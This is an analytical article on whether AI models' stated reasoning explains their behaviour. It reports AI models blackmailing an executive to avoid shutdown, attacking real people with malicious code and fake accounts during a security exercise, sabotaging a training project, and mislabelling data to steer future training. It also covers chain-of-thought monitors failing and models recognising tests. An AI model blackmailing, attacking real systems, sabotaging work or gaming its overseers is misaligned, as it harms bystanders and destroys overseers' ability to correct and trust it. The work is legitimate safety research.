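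Anthropic wrote the emails so that blackmail looked like the only way out. For example, colleagues have already failed to change Johnson's mind, and nobody can reach the chief executive in time. The researchers also kept revising the prompts to make two Claude models misbehave more often. The resulting rates therefore don't estimate how often this would happen in ordinary use, but one can still compare versions of the scenario. Anthropic ran each version 100 times on each of 16 models, including these:

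| Model | Blackmail, threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, threat only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | about 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | about 0% |

No model blackmailed anyone when both the threat and the conflict were absent, so something about the threat or the conflict caused the blackmail. The threat alone wasn't enough to make GPT-4.1 blackmail anyone, though.

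The models often cited survival in their reasoning. GPT-4.5 wrote of an "imminent threat of termination to my existence", and other chains of thought contained lines such as "Self-preservation is critical". But some models argued that they had served the company well, so shutting them down must be bad for it. Others doubted that the new system had the same priorities. Anthropic thought a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning about the company's interests and suspicion of the set-up had probably all contributed, but couldn't say how much each mattered.

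### Writing that the scenario is real

Anthropic then added a notice to the prompt telling the model to work out whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment before going on. Claude Opus 4 received this prompt 500 times. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the 107 runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the 324 runs where it wrote that it was in an evaluation. It reached no verdict in the other 69 runs.

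Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it wrote that the scenario was real, but this doesn't show that believing so caused the blackmail, because the researchers didn't control which verdict the model wrote. Every run had the same prompt, and something earlier in the reasoning could have produced both the verdict and the blackmail. For example, a run that began by treating the emails as an emergency might have been more likely both to call them real and to look for leverage. Or the model might already have been leaning towards blackmail and written a verdict to fit. Anthropic says it can't be sure of any conclusion here, because the stated reasoning may not be faithful.

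A better test would stop one run just before the verdict and have the model continue from that point many times. The model would write "real" in some continuations and "evaluation" in others, all following the same earlier text. If blackmail was still more common after "real", the written verdict would be affecting the behaviour. Even then, the test would only measure the effect of the written sentence, and the model might represent its situation differently internally. Another approach is to change how the prompt describes the situation, as testers later did when they told a model that its hacking target was real.

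### Removing a sentence by resampling

Macar and colleagues applied this kind of resampling to the motives stated by four reasoning models: two Qwen models, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Ultra and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1. Their prompt was a variant of Anthropic's in which Alex has no stated goal and the new management simply rejects its "current approach". They took 20 chains of thought per model, all ending in blackmail, and had another model label each sentence by its function. The labels included self-preservation ("My primary goal is survival") and identifying leverage (noticing that the affair makes Johnson vulnerable).

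They measured the effect of a sentence as follows:

1. Cut the chain just before the sentence.
2. Let the model continue from there 100 times.
3. Keep the continuations that begin with a sentence of different meaning. Software scores how similar two sentences are, and a score below the median counts as different.
4. Have a judge model sort each final response into one of six outcomes, ranging from explicit blackmail to accepting the shutdown.
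5. Compare these outcomes with the outcomes when the original sentence stays in place.

The comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. If p(a) is the share of runs with outcome a when the sentence is present, and q(a) is the share without it, then

effect = Σ q(a) ln[q(a) / p(a)]

The effect is zero if each outcome is equally common in both cases. It has no sign, so it can't show whether a sentence made blackmail more or less likely. It also counts shifts between, say, explicit blackmail and veiled threats.

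The weakness of this procedure is that the model may write the same idea a few sentences later. Suppose the chosen sentence is a plan to threaten Johnson, and the model blackmails in 80% of runs that contain it. Of 100 continuations, 50 begin with something else. In 40 of those, the model comes back to the plan later, and 38 of them end in blackmail. In the remaining 10 the plan never returns, and only 2 end in blackmail. Treating every other response as a single outcome gives:

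| Runs | Blackmail | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Plan sentence present | 80% | – |
| Different sentence in its place | 40 of 50 (80%) | 0 |
| Different sentence, and the plan never returns | 2 of 10 (20%) | 0.2 ln(0.2/0.8) + 0.8 ln(0.8/0.2) = 0.83 |

The simple procedure would suggest that the plan had no effect, because the model usually restored it.

Macar and colleagues deal with this by removing the idea repeatedly. After each resampling, they find the new sentence most similar to the one they removed. If it is similar enough, they resample again from where it appears, and they continue until the idea no longer returns. The number of rounds is the sentence's resilience. They then calculate a corrected effect using only continuations in which nothing similar appears anywhere after the point of removal.

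### Self-preservation sentences had almost no effect

Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience in all four models and disappeared after roughly one to four rounds. Their corrected effect was only about 0.001 to 0.003. In the two-outcome example, a fall in blackmail from 80% to 78% would give an effect of 0.001, and a fall to 77% just under 0.003. The difference between two batches of 100 runs at an 80% rate has a standard error of nearly six percentage points, so a change this small can't be detected for any one sentence, and the result is best read as no detectable effect.

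Sentences that formed a plan had larger corrected effects. One example was a plan for an email "making it clear that his affair will be exposed". In a 2026 presentation of the work, Macar and colleagues say that sentences identifying leverage also ranked above self-preservation sentences in both resilience and effect. Before the correction, all the categories looked about equally important, so a developer who only deleted sentences and resampled would have missed the difference.

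However, the correction itself produces part of the large effect of plans. A model that never writes anything resembling a plan to threaten Johnson is unlikely to threaten him, so keeping only runs without such a plan also selects runs that were already heading toward a different outcome. This selection should make effects look larger, which makes the tiny figure for self-preservation more convincing.

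Two other features of the method could make that figure too small. The similarity score may not match "my survival comes first" with "I have to stop the wipe", which would leave the motive in some runs that supposedly lack it. A plan can also contain the motive. Macar and colleagues classify as a plan one sentence about threatening Johnson "unless he cancels the wipe", and that plan seems to have no purpose other than avoiding the wipe.

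Inserting self-preservation statements into the chain of thought barely changed the blackmail rate, whether the statements were foreign to the context or ones the model itself might have written there. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the rate may have little room to rise in chains of thought that already tend to lead to blackmail.

By contrast, sentences expressing doubt, ethical concerns or alternatives reduced blackmail substantially, in some cases by 100%, when the researchers sampled them from the model at that point in its reasoning. Handwritten sentences with similar meanings had an average effect close to zero. The model often ignored them, for instance continuing to discuss Johnson's passcode after "Actually, I'm not sure about this." A developer who tests a reason by typing in a replacement may therefore wrongly conclude that the reasoning doesn't matter. This may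 not apply to every task, since in mathematics problems the model ignored handwritten insertions less often than resampled ones.

### The threat can matter when the sentence doesn't

This result is compatible with Anthropic's finding that removing both the threat of replacement and the goal conflict eliminated blackmail, because the two experiments test different hypotheses. Anthropic changed the situation, while Macar and colleagues left the threat in the prompt and removed sentences about it from the reasoning. A model can respond to a threat in its inbox without first writing that it wants to survive.

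Training a model not to write about its survival, or filtering out such sentences, would probably have little effect on the blackmail. It would also remove a useful clue, because those sentences point to the threat, and changing the threat affects the behaviour. To interrupt a run, it would make more sense to watch for the moment when the model identifies the affair as leverage.

Macar and colleagues call their result a null finding and don't claim to have settled whether current models try to preserve themselves. A motive may act inside the model without appearing in the text, though they argue that this is less likely in a complicated scenario, where the model needs to write down its goals and conclusions to reason with them. Their prompt weakens this argument somewhat, because it tells the model to analyse what the situation means for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. Some of the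 self-preservation sentences may just be answers to that instruction.

Another of their experiments shows how a cause that a chain of thought doesn't mention can still influence it. They took 40 multiple-choice questions on which a professor's supposed opinion made a small DeepSeek-R1 model more likely to choose a wrong answer. For each question, they selected a chain that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They then removed the hint from the question and gave the model progressively longer openings of the chain, sampling 100 continuations from each.

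The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually, with no single sentence causing most of the change. The hint also made the model write "Wait" 30% less often, which suggests it reconsidered less. If a wish to survive worked the same way, it could slightly bias many sentences about leverage and plans, and removing the few sentences that mention survival would reveal very little.

Macar and colleagues found a similar pattern when Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview job applicants whose CVs were identical except for the name. The model's reasoning almost never gave ethnicity or gender as a reason. But differences in which ordinary remarks it included, such as those about seniority or relevant skills, statistically accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference in decisions between names suggesting a Black woman and names suggesting a white man. This figure comes from a regression,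 so it is weaker causal evidence than the resampling, and the mediation was statistically significant for only five of the eight CVs.

### Blackmail in newer models

Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, from May 2026, reports that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 onward has blackmailed anyone in this test. The result is less impressive for Haiku 4.5, because Anthropic had trained it on similar scenarios. The same kind of training brought Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but the model still misbehaved more often than later models in situations unlike that training.

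The newer models may also recognise the test. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of a model turns internal activations into text and another tries to reconstruct the activations from that text. Training rewards both copies for accurate reconstructions. In blackmail tests where Claude behaved well and wrote nothing about being tested, the method produced descriptions such as "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me." The descriptions sometimes contain invented details, so they too are only hypotheses about what the model represents. They also don't show that Claude would have used blackmail if it had believed the scenario was real.

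In *Teaching Claude Why*, the longer research version of Anthropic's post, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) concluded that the behaviour came mostly from gaps in safety training, rather than from later training encouraging it by accident. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools. The researchers think that in an unfamiliar agent scenario the model relied on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction in which AIs behave badly.

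Two main pieces of evidence support the explanation that the model learned this behaviour from stories. In a related sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about Claude's principles, together with stories about well-behaved AIs, also reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The training result shows that stories can counteract the behaviour, but it doesn't prove that other stories caused it. If the explanation is right, it could also explain why the model wrote sentences about self-preservation that had no effect on what it did. A model continuing a familiar kind of story might write both the AI's speech about survival and the blackmail, without the first causing the second.

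*Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State* (2026) reports a small experiment that looked for a cause in the activations of Google's Gemma 3 12B. The experiment compared how the model represents desperate and calm versions of the same sentences, then pushed its activations in one direction or the other during the scenario. Blackmail fell from 67% to 13% with a push towards calm, and the text stayed coherent. Blackmail rose to 80% with a push towards desperation, but with only 15 to 20 runs per condition, that rise could easily be chance. The fall is harder to dismiss, but the experiment had no random push of the same strength for comparison, and its author gives the emotional interpretation only about a 50% chance of being right.

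Newer models still show other kinds of harmful behaviour. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report that Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged a simulated AI training project in 11 of 20 runs. They also tested a motive that appeared in the reasoning of several Claude models, and found good support for this one.

In that test, a model had to label transcripts by whether another model had followed its operator's instructions. In all 18 transcripts, the other model had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". According to the prompt, developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4% of 90 calls. Some Claude models wrote that the correct label would teach future models to obey harmful requests.

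Lynch and colleagues then reversed the stated consequence, so that the wrong label would discourage refusals, and left the transcripts unchanged. Opus 4.8's error rate fell to 3.3%. Claude Mythos Preview's fell from 85.6% to 16.7%, compared with 27.8% when the prompt mentioned no consequence. The researchers also inspected errors that remained when the prompt mentioned no consequence. In these, the models usually treated an ethical refusal as a form of compliance, which a stricter definition of the label would address.

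The researchers chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to care about, so the rates may not apply to other labelling tasks. Their test also changed the consequence that the motive was about, much as Anthropic removed the threat of replacement. The result is good evidence that the consequence influenced the labels. But Lynch and colleagues didn't remove the sentences about training and then resample, so those sentences could have had as little effect as the ones about survival.

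## A security test that reached real targets: did the model act because it thought they were simulated?

A model can also justify an action with a claim about its situation. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, a security exercise in which it had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and turned off the safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 acted against real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

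The worst case involved a real software project unrelated to the exercise. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to the project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer didn't accept the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

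During the run, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was targeting as "personas", as if the designers of the exercise had invented them. This suggests that it attacked because it believed the maintainer wasn't real. If so, clear information that the maintainer is a real person should stop the attack. If the belief was only a justification, the same information might change what the model says but not stop the attack.

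### The model's grounds for calling the maintainer simulated

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of AISI's investigation. Mythos 5 often stated that the maintainer was simulated, both in the original run and afterwards, which fits the hypothesis, but it gave poor reasons. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, its most common bad argument was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, so the maintainer must be an AI agent. Many human programmers keep such a file because they use Claude as an assistant. Mythos 5 also sometimes cited dates in 2026 as a sign of a synthetic environment, although the year really was 2026.

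Another argument was circular because it assumed that attacking the maintainer was the solution. Mythos 5 reasoned that the exercise must have a solution and that responsible designers would never require an attack on a stranger, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise.

The researchers listed 15 types of invalid argument, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Less capable Anthropic models used these arguments less often, so a lack of ability doesn't explain them. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that Mythos 5 was probably engaging in "motivated reasoning", in which it interpreted the evidence in a way that favored conclusions that let it continue the task.

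The model's reasoning may have been one-sided for a more innocent reason. Security exercises often use simulated networks, and a model that starts out confident that its targets are simulated will read ambiguous signs as evidence of simulation. Even if the reasoning was biased, the resulting belief could still have caused the attack. Reading the arguments more closely wouldn't show whether it did, so the researchers changed what the model knew about the maintainer.

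### Rebuilding the scenario

When a task becomes too long for a model to process at once, the software condenses the work so far into a summary and the model continues from there. AISI used such a summary to restart the run:

1. The researchers made a summary of the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. In every version, they replaced misleading words such as "personas" with neutral ones.
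2. They added up to 16 clarifications. These stated, for example, that the model was on the live internet, that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, and that the attack would affect real people.
3. They let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the results of its tool calls, so nothing reached the real internet.
4. They ran 25 samples with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to 16, which makes 225 runs per model.
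5. Claude Opus 5 classified each run. Completing a harmful action against the maintainer, attempting one or preparing for one all counted as continuing the attack.

Telling Mythos 5 that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person did not lower its attack rate. With all 16 clarifications, it continued the attack in 25 of 25 runs. If the runs are independent, a true rate below 89% would produce this result less than 5% of the time.

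The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and Mythos 5 continued in only 3 of 25 runs. Something in the summary could evidently make the model change course, and a section with a direct order did so when 16 pieces of information had not. The new section also repeated that the targets were real and told the model to undo its earlier actions, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of the prohibition.

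This is strong evidence against the simple hypothesis, but only for an attack already under way. The summary still contained the plan and listed further attacks as next steps, so the clarifications contradicted the text around them. The replays therefore test whether the information makes Mythos 5 stop. A belief that the maintainer was simulated could still have mattered earlier, when the model first chose this route.

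### Asking the model whether the attack would do harm

The researchers also gave Mythos 5 the same edited summaries and, instead of letting it continue, asked whether attacking would harm a real person and whether it was in scope. As they added clarifications, the model answered more often that the attack would be harmful and out of scope, and with about four clarifications it gave these answers more often than not. The attack rate stayed the same as clarifications were added.

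It is tempting to conclude that Mythos 5 knew the attack was harmful and carried it out anyway. But the answer and the action come from separate continuations of the same summary s:

answer ~ M(· | s, "would this harm a real person?")

action ~ M(· | s, "continue the task")

Mythos 5's answer isn't part of the text that led to the attack, so it can't have influenced the attack. The question also raises the subject of harm, which the model may never consider while it is working. Across the models tested, 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The answer shows that Mythos 5 can work out from the summary that the attack is harmful, but not that it did so during the attack or that a judgement about harm governed its actions. Similarly, if it had answered that the maintainer was simulated, that wouldn't prove that this belief had caused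 the attack.

The results also depend on how the question is worded. Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol often attacked in situations where they said a real person would be harmed. But when they were asked only whether the maintainer was real, there was little or no gap between their answers and their actions. When the researchers had Mythos 5 investigate the maintainer over several turns, it reported in every run that the maintainer was simulated.

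The researchers also asked Mythos 5 about the maintainer after every turn in the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it called the maintainer simulated. New evidence doesn't seem to explain this. Opus 5 judged that the tool results were evidence against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs, and evidence for a link in only one. The stated belief may therefore have been partly a result of the attack, much as Haiku's cosine was a result of the answer it was supposed to produce.

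### Anthropic's four other incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four other incidents in which Claude models gained access to real systems during security exercises. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. In July, Anthropic had explained three of the incidents by saying that Claude apparently thought its targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic now regrets making strong claims about "what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said it believed".

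Some statements in the new assessment still rest on reading the models' reasoning. In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Anthropic concluded from the model's reasoning that it recognised the company as real but assumed it was in scope. The statement that Mythos 5 was indifferent to whether its surroundings were real rests partly on five remarks in which it said, in effect, that its next step would work either way. It made none of these remarks while considering a harmful action.

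The claim that Mythos 5 discounted evidence is based on reading its reasoning and on an experiment. In the run examined, the model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. In its reasoning, it treated the results of its actions as part of a simulation 72% of the time and clearly recognised them as signs of the real internet 1% of the time. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the same results one at a time without the rest of the run, judged 79% of them to be from real systems. The context therefore changed how the model interpreted the evidence. But the comparison removes all the context at once, including the false statement that there was no internet access, so it can't show how much of the difference came from a drive to finish the task.

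Anthropic's firmest causal evidence comes from editing the runs and resampling:

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to the upload | Signs that the internet was real | It said the target might be real in 88% of replays, up from 11%. Actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. |
| Mythos 5 | A line stating outright that the host was on the public internet | No uploads by the original route. In 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to upload. |
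| Mythos 5, near harmful actions | A reminder of which systems were in scope | It stopped in 90% of replays if the reminder came last, 40% if it came three turns earlier, and never without one. |
| Internal research model, after seeing a real company's name | A fictitious name instead | It backed off in none of the replays, down from 5.5%. |
| Internal research model, same point | Its reasoning began with a statement that the target was real | It backed off in every replay, compared with 14% after a neutral opening. |

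The first row agrees with AISI's result, since the evidence changed what Mythos 5 said about its situation but not what it did. The second row seems to conflict with it, because a single line was enough to stop the original plan. One likely reason is that Anthropic put the line in the latest tool result, before the model had committed to the upload, while AISI's clarifications were spread through a long summary of an attack in progress. The third row supports this explanation, because the reminder lost much of its effect within three turns. Anthropic also counted only uploads by one route, whereas AISI counted any continued attack, including preparation.

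The original hypothesis, that the model acted because it thought the targets were simulated, fits the internal research model better. Statements about the target in its reasoning strongly affected whether it continued, although such a blunt opening may have worked partly as an instruction. Opus 4.7 instead responded to whether the attack was authorised, going ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised it. All three models attacked real systems, but information that would stop one wouldn't necessarily stop another.

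Anthropic says it trusts the resampling results less than the models' reasoning and answers, because researchers have less experience interpreting resampling and small details of a replay can affect its outcome. That caution is fair, but resampling is the only one of these methods that changes a suspected cause and measures whether the action changes.

Neither organisation knows why Mythos 5 reasons this way. AISI suspects that training favoured conclusions that let a model complete its task, but calls its evidence relatively indirect. Anthropic searched its training data and found no single root cause. It did find experimentally that adding more alignment training reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, so this may be a remedy. The same change may also explain the improvement in its newer models, but that is still a hypothesis.

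### What the replays leave open

The replays can't show whether Mythos 5 believed the clarifications, because the model may discount the edited text. Its changed answers are the best evidence that it believed them, but those answers are also only text it produced. Anthropic looked for the belief in the model's activations, using the method that turns activations into text. In the package incident, Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated during 234 actions, and for 44 of these the method produced a description indicating that the environment was real. Anthropic considers this only weak evidence.

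Another problem is that AISI's replays really were simulations, so a model that doubted the clarifications would have been right. Mythos 5 considered the possibility of simulated tool results in only 9% of the replays, so such doubts probably don't explain the result, though a model can respond to a suspicion without writing it down.

Such suspicions make newer models harder to judge. Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated security exercises and measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs, Opus 5 in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer Claude models also suspected far more often that they were in a test of alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. AISI therefore can't tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's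 *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this.

A low rate can also result from practical obstacles. GPT-5.5 never delivered malicious code either, but its reasoning mostly cited such obstacles, so it might deliver some where an attack is easier.

A model that says it is being tested may mean that its targets are fake, which gives it a reason to go ahead, or that testers are judging its conduct, which gives it a reason to hold back. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs. It could do so less often on the real internet. As with the verdicts in the blackmail test, these are only correlations.

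AISI advises evaluators to count harmful behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's output describes its environment as simulated, since models have produced such descriptions while attacking real people. Anthropic tested new automated monitors that check a model's chain of thought for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have missed the package incident because they classified the environment as simulated based on Mythos 5's reasoning.

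## Predicting what a model will do from its explanations

The shutdown, blackmail and security cases each tested a single stated reason. A developer also needs to know how far to trust a model's explanations in general before running any experiment. One measure is simulatability, which is how well the explanations let an observer predict the model's behaviour.

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) illustrates the idea with birds. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. If it answers no, its explanation was a poor guide to how it decides. GPT-4 and other models of the time often failed tests like this, and explanations that people found more plausible did not predict the models' answers any better.

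An explanation can help a developer predict what a model will do even if the rule it states is a bad one. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes a hypothetical model that reports refusing prompts if and only if they contain the word "bomb". That would be a silly policy, but if the report is accurate, the developer knows exactly when the model will refuse a harmless request.

Two studies applied this test to newer models in 2026 and got opposite results. Mayne, Kang and colleagues found in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that explanations help an observer predict what a model will do. Karvonen and colleagues, who traced Gemma's coding error to two parameter names, found that the models' own explanations added nothing to what an observer could already work out.

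### Measuring how much an explanation helps

An observer can often guess a model's answer without any explanation. Mayne and colleagues therefore measure accuracy with and without the explanation, and divide the improvement by the largest improvement possible:

normalized simulatability gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%, meaning the explanation removed 30% of the observer's errors. A rise from 0.60 to 0.66 is also six points, but the gain is only 15% because the observer started with more errors. The gain is negative if the explanation makes the predictions worse.

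Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most of the questions came from tables of data about patients, employees, bank customers and people in a census. A template turned each row into a short description, and the model had to make a prediction, such as whether an employee would soon leave the company. The rest were moral dilemmas about self-driving cars. The test had four steps:

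1. The model answers a question and explains its answer, in random order.
2. The researchers choose a similar question. For the tables, this is another real row that differs in at most two features, which avoids impossible combinations.
3. A second model, the predictor, sees the first question, the answer and the new question. It guesses how the first model will answer the new question, once without the explanation and once with it.
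4. The first model answers the new question, and the researchers check the guesses.

They repeated this with five predictors and averaged the results. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains between 11.0% and 36.5%. These are some of the results:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalized gain | All five predictors wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
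| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 81.1% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but beyond a modest size, larger models' explanations were no more useful. Some of the remaining prediction errors come from random variation in the models' answers. In Gemma 3 27B, this variation accounts for only a small part of the errors, since a predictor that always knew the model's most common answer would have reached a gain of 91%.

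The gain also varied widely between subjects. It was 42.8% on questions about diabetes but only 6.0% on the moral dilemmas, where explanations from every Gemma 3 model made predictions significantly worse. The gain was also low on a separate set of questions about social stereotypes, at 9.4% for Qwen 3 32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B. A developer investigating a biased decision should therefore expect explanations to help less than the overall figures suggest.

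Better predictors also benefited less from the explanations. The two strongest gained about five percentage points, while the other three gained 11 or 12. This is partly because the stronger ones made fewer errors to begin with, but a gap remains after normalizing for that, with gains of roughly 24% for the stronger predictors and 34% for the others. The two strongest predictors are now old, and a current model might gain even less.

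### Explanations that mislead every predictor

The last column of the table shows how often all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call such explanations highly misleading. They made up about 5% to 15% of all explanations, depending on the model.

In one example, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma about a car whose brakes had failed. If the car continued straight, it would hit a barrier and kill the four men inside. If it swerved, it would kill four women crossing on a red light. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight and explained that this is generally preferable to swerving into pedestrians. The researchers then put the women in the car and the men on the crossing, and GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. Claude Opus 4.5 made the same two choices and also justified the first by a principle against taking active measures.

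In both versions, the models chose the option that killed the men. This suggests that gender influenced the choice and that the principle about swerving did not determine it. But each model answered each version only once, so the difference between its two answers could be due to chance. In another dilemma, GPT-5.2 wrote that it was choosing arbitrarily, and a single answer can't show whether that was true.

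In a more ordinary case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to predict from 1994 census data whether a woman earned more than $50,000. It predicted that she did, citing mainly her job as an executive. When her description changed from white and never married to Black and divorced, it predicted that she didn't, although its explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both changed at once, the case doesn't show which one mattered. Across models, highly misleading explanations were more likely when education or occupation changed but not when race did, so the explanations didn't generally seem to leave out the influence of race.

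"Highly misleading" is also somewhat too strong. It covers every case where all five predictors were wrong when given the explanation, including cases where they would have been wrong without it. Some of these explanations may have been merely unhelpful.

### Finding odd behaviour in real conversations

Karvonen and colleagues wanted to test explanations on behaviour that nobody had planted or planned. Their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), looks for unexpected behaviour in ordinary use and investigates it by editing the prompt. Gemma's mistake about `randomNum(max, min)` is a good example of its four stages:

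1. **Sample.** The model under study answers thousands of prompts, 30 times each. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. One asked Gemma to explain a 50-line animation script that contained the function.
2. **Screen.** An investigator model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and flags anything unexpected. It noticed that Gemma often gave the wrong range for the function's output. It then wrote a yes/no question that another model could use to recognise the error in any response, and this question stayed the same for the rest of the investigation.
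3. **Investigate.** The investigator proposes causes and tests them, typically with 10 to 15 edits. After each edit, Gemma answers another 30 times.
4. **Verify.** A judge model reviews the experiments and scores how well they support the investigator's explanation.

The third stage tested the parameter names more closely and also tested some rival explanations:

| Prompt | Wrong range |
|---|---|
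| Original, with `max` and `min` | 87% |
| Both renamed, to `a` and `b` | 3% |
| Only `max` renamed, to `a` | 17% |
| Only `min` renamed, to `offset` | 7% |
| Renamed to `upper` and `lower` | 57% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added on what each parameter does | 73% |
| Gemma asked to find bugs | 43% |

Renaming either parameter removed most of the errors, so the mistake depended on the two names appearing together and evidently not on the rest of the script. Gemma usually did the arithmetic correctly before giving the wrong range, so a developer who checked only its steps would usually have found no error.

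The investigator also rejected the idea that Gemma was being helpful by not pointing out a bug, since the error persisted when the prompt asked for bugs. But that request halved the error rate, from 87% to 43%, so helpfulness looks like a partial cause. Karvonen and colleagues warn that many of CHIVE's explanations are probably incomplete or partly wrong, so their prediction tests use only the measured effects of the edits as the right answers.

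One such investigation costs a dollar or two. CHIVE also found a model that turned a light comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story remained a comedy when "love" replaced "hooked on".

### A show chosen for its place in a list

In most of these experiments, the models answered without a chain of thought. Karvonen and colleagues also ran CHIVE on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on and found cases where the reasoning gave the wrong cause.

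In one case, a user listed 14 television shows and asked for a short story about any two of them. Qwen picked *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses. The reason it gave in its chain of thought was that the show had been a big hit. The show was also first in the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen picked it in only 4 of 30 responses.

A reader who believed the stated reason would have wrongly predicted that moving the show to the end of the list would make no difference, since it was just as famous there. A random choice of two shows from 14 would include any given show about four times in 30, so fame gave the show no visible advantage at the end of the list. Fame could still have helped when the show was first. Putting an obscure show first would test that.

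A chain of thought can also give an observer no basis for predicting the response. Another user asked for an alternate history in which US president Woodrow Wilson was the world's first fascist dictator. Qwen described the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, and in 27 of the 30 it didn't discuss how to portray him in its reasoning. When the investigator replaced Wilson's name with an invented one, the peace-seeking description appeared in only 3 of 30 responses.

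### Asking the models to explain themselves

To test explanations more generally, Karvonen and colleagues turned the experiments into prediction questions. The observer sees the whole transcript, the behaviour and its rate, and a description of one edit, then judges whether the edit would change that rate by at least 30 percentage points. Half the edits had made a large difference and the rest had made little or none.

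The researchers then asked Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B why they had behaved as they did. Five observers, ranging from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, received these explanations along with the transcript. The untrained models' explanations didn't improve any observer's predictions.

Next, the researchers trained both models on reports from CHIVE's investigations, which listed the causes and the experiments that supported them. The trained models' explanations helped the weaker observers but made the stronger ones less accurate. The models had learned to name specific causes and edits confidently, but they were often wrong. Strong observers could already predict fairly well from the transcript, so believing the explanations was more likely to make their predictions worse.

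Training worked better when the models only had to say whether a proposed edit, such as renaming `max` and `min`, would change their answer. Both models improved greatly on investigations they hadn't seen, and did about as well as Opus 4.8 given the same transcripts. This task is easier because someone else has already thought of the cause. Asking about a specific edit may still be more useful to a developer than asking "why?", though Karvonen and colleagues point out that anyone able to run the edit would learn more by running it. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) has since used CHIVE to produce training questions of this kind for a newer Qwen model.

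### Tools that read the model's activations

If models don't explain such behaviour well, their internal activity might reveal more. Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 three tools for examining this activity. One answers questions about a model's activations, and another, described earlier, turns activations into text. The third, a sparse autoencoder, breaks activations into features with short labels.

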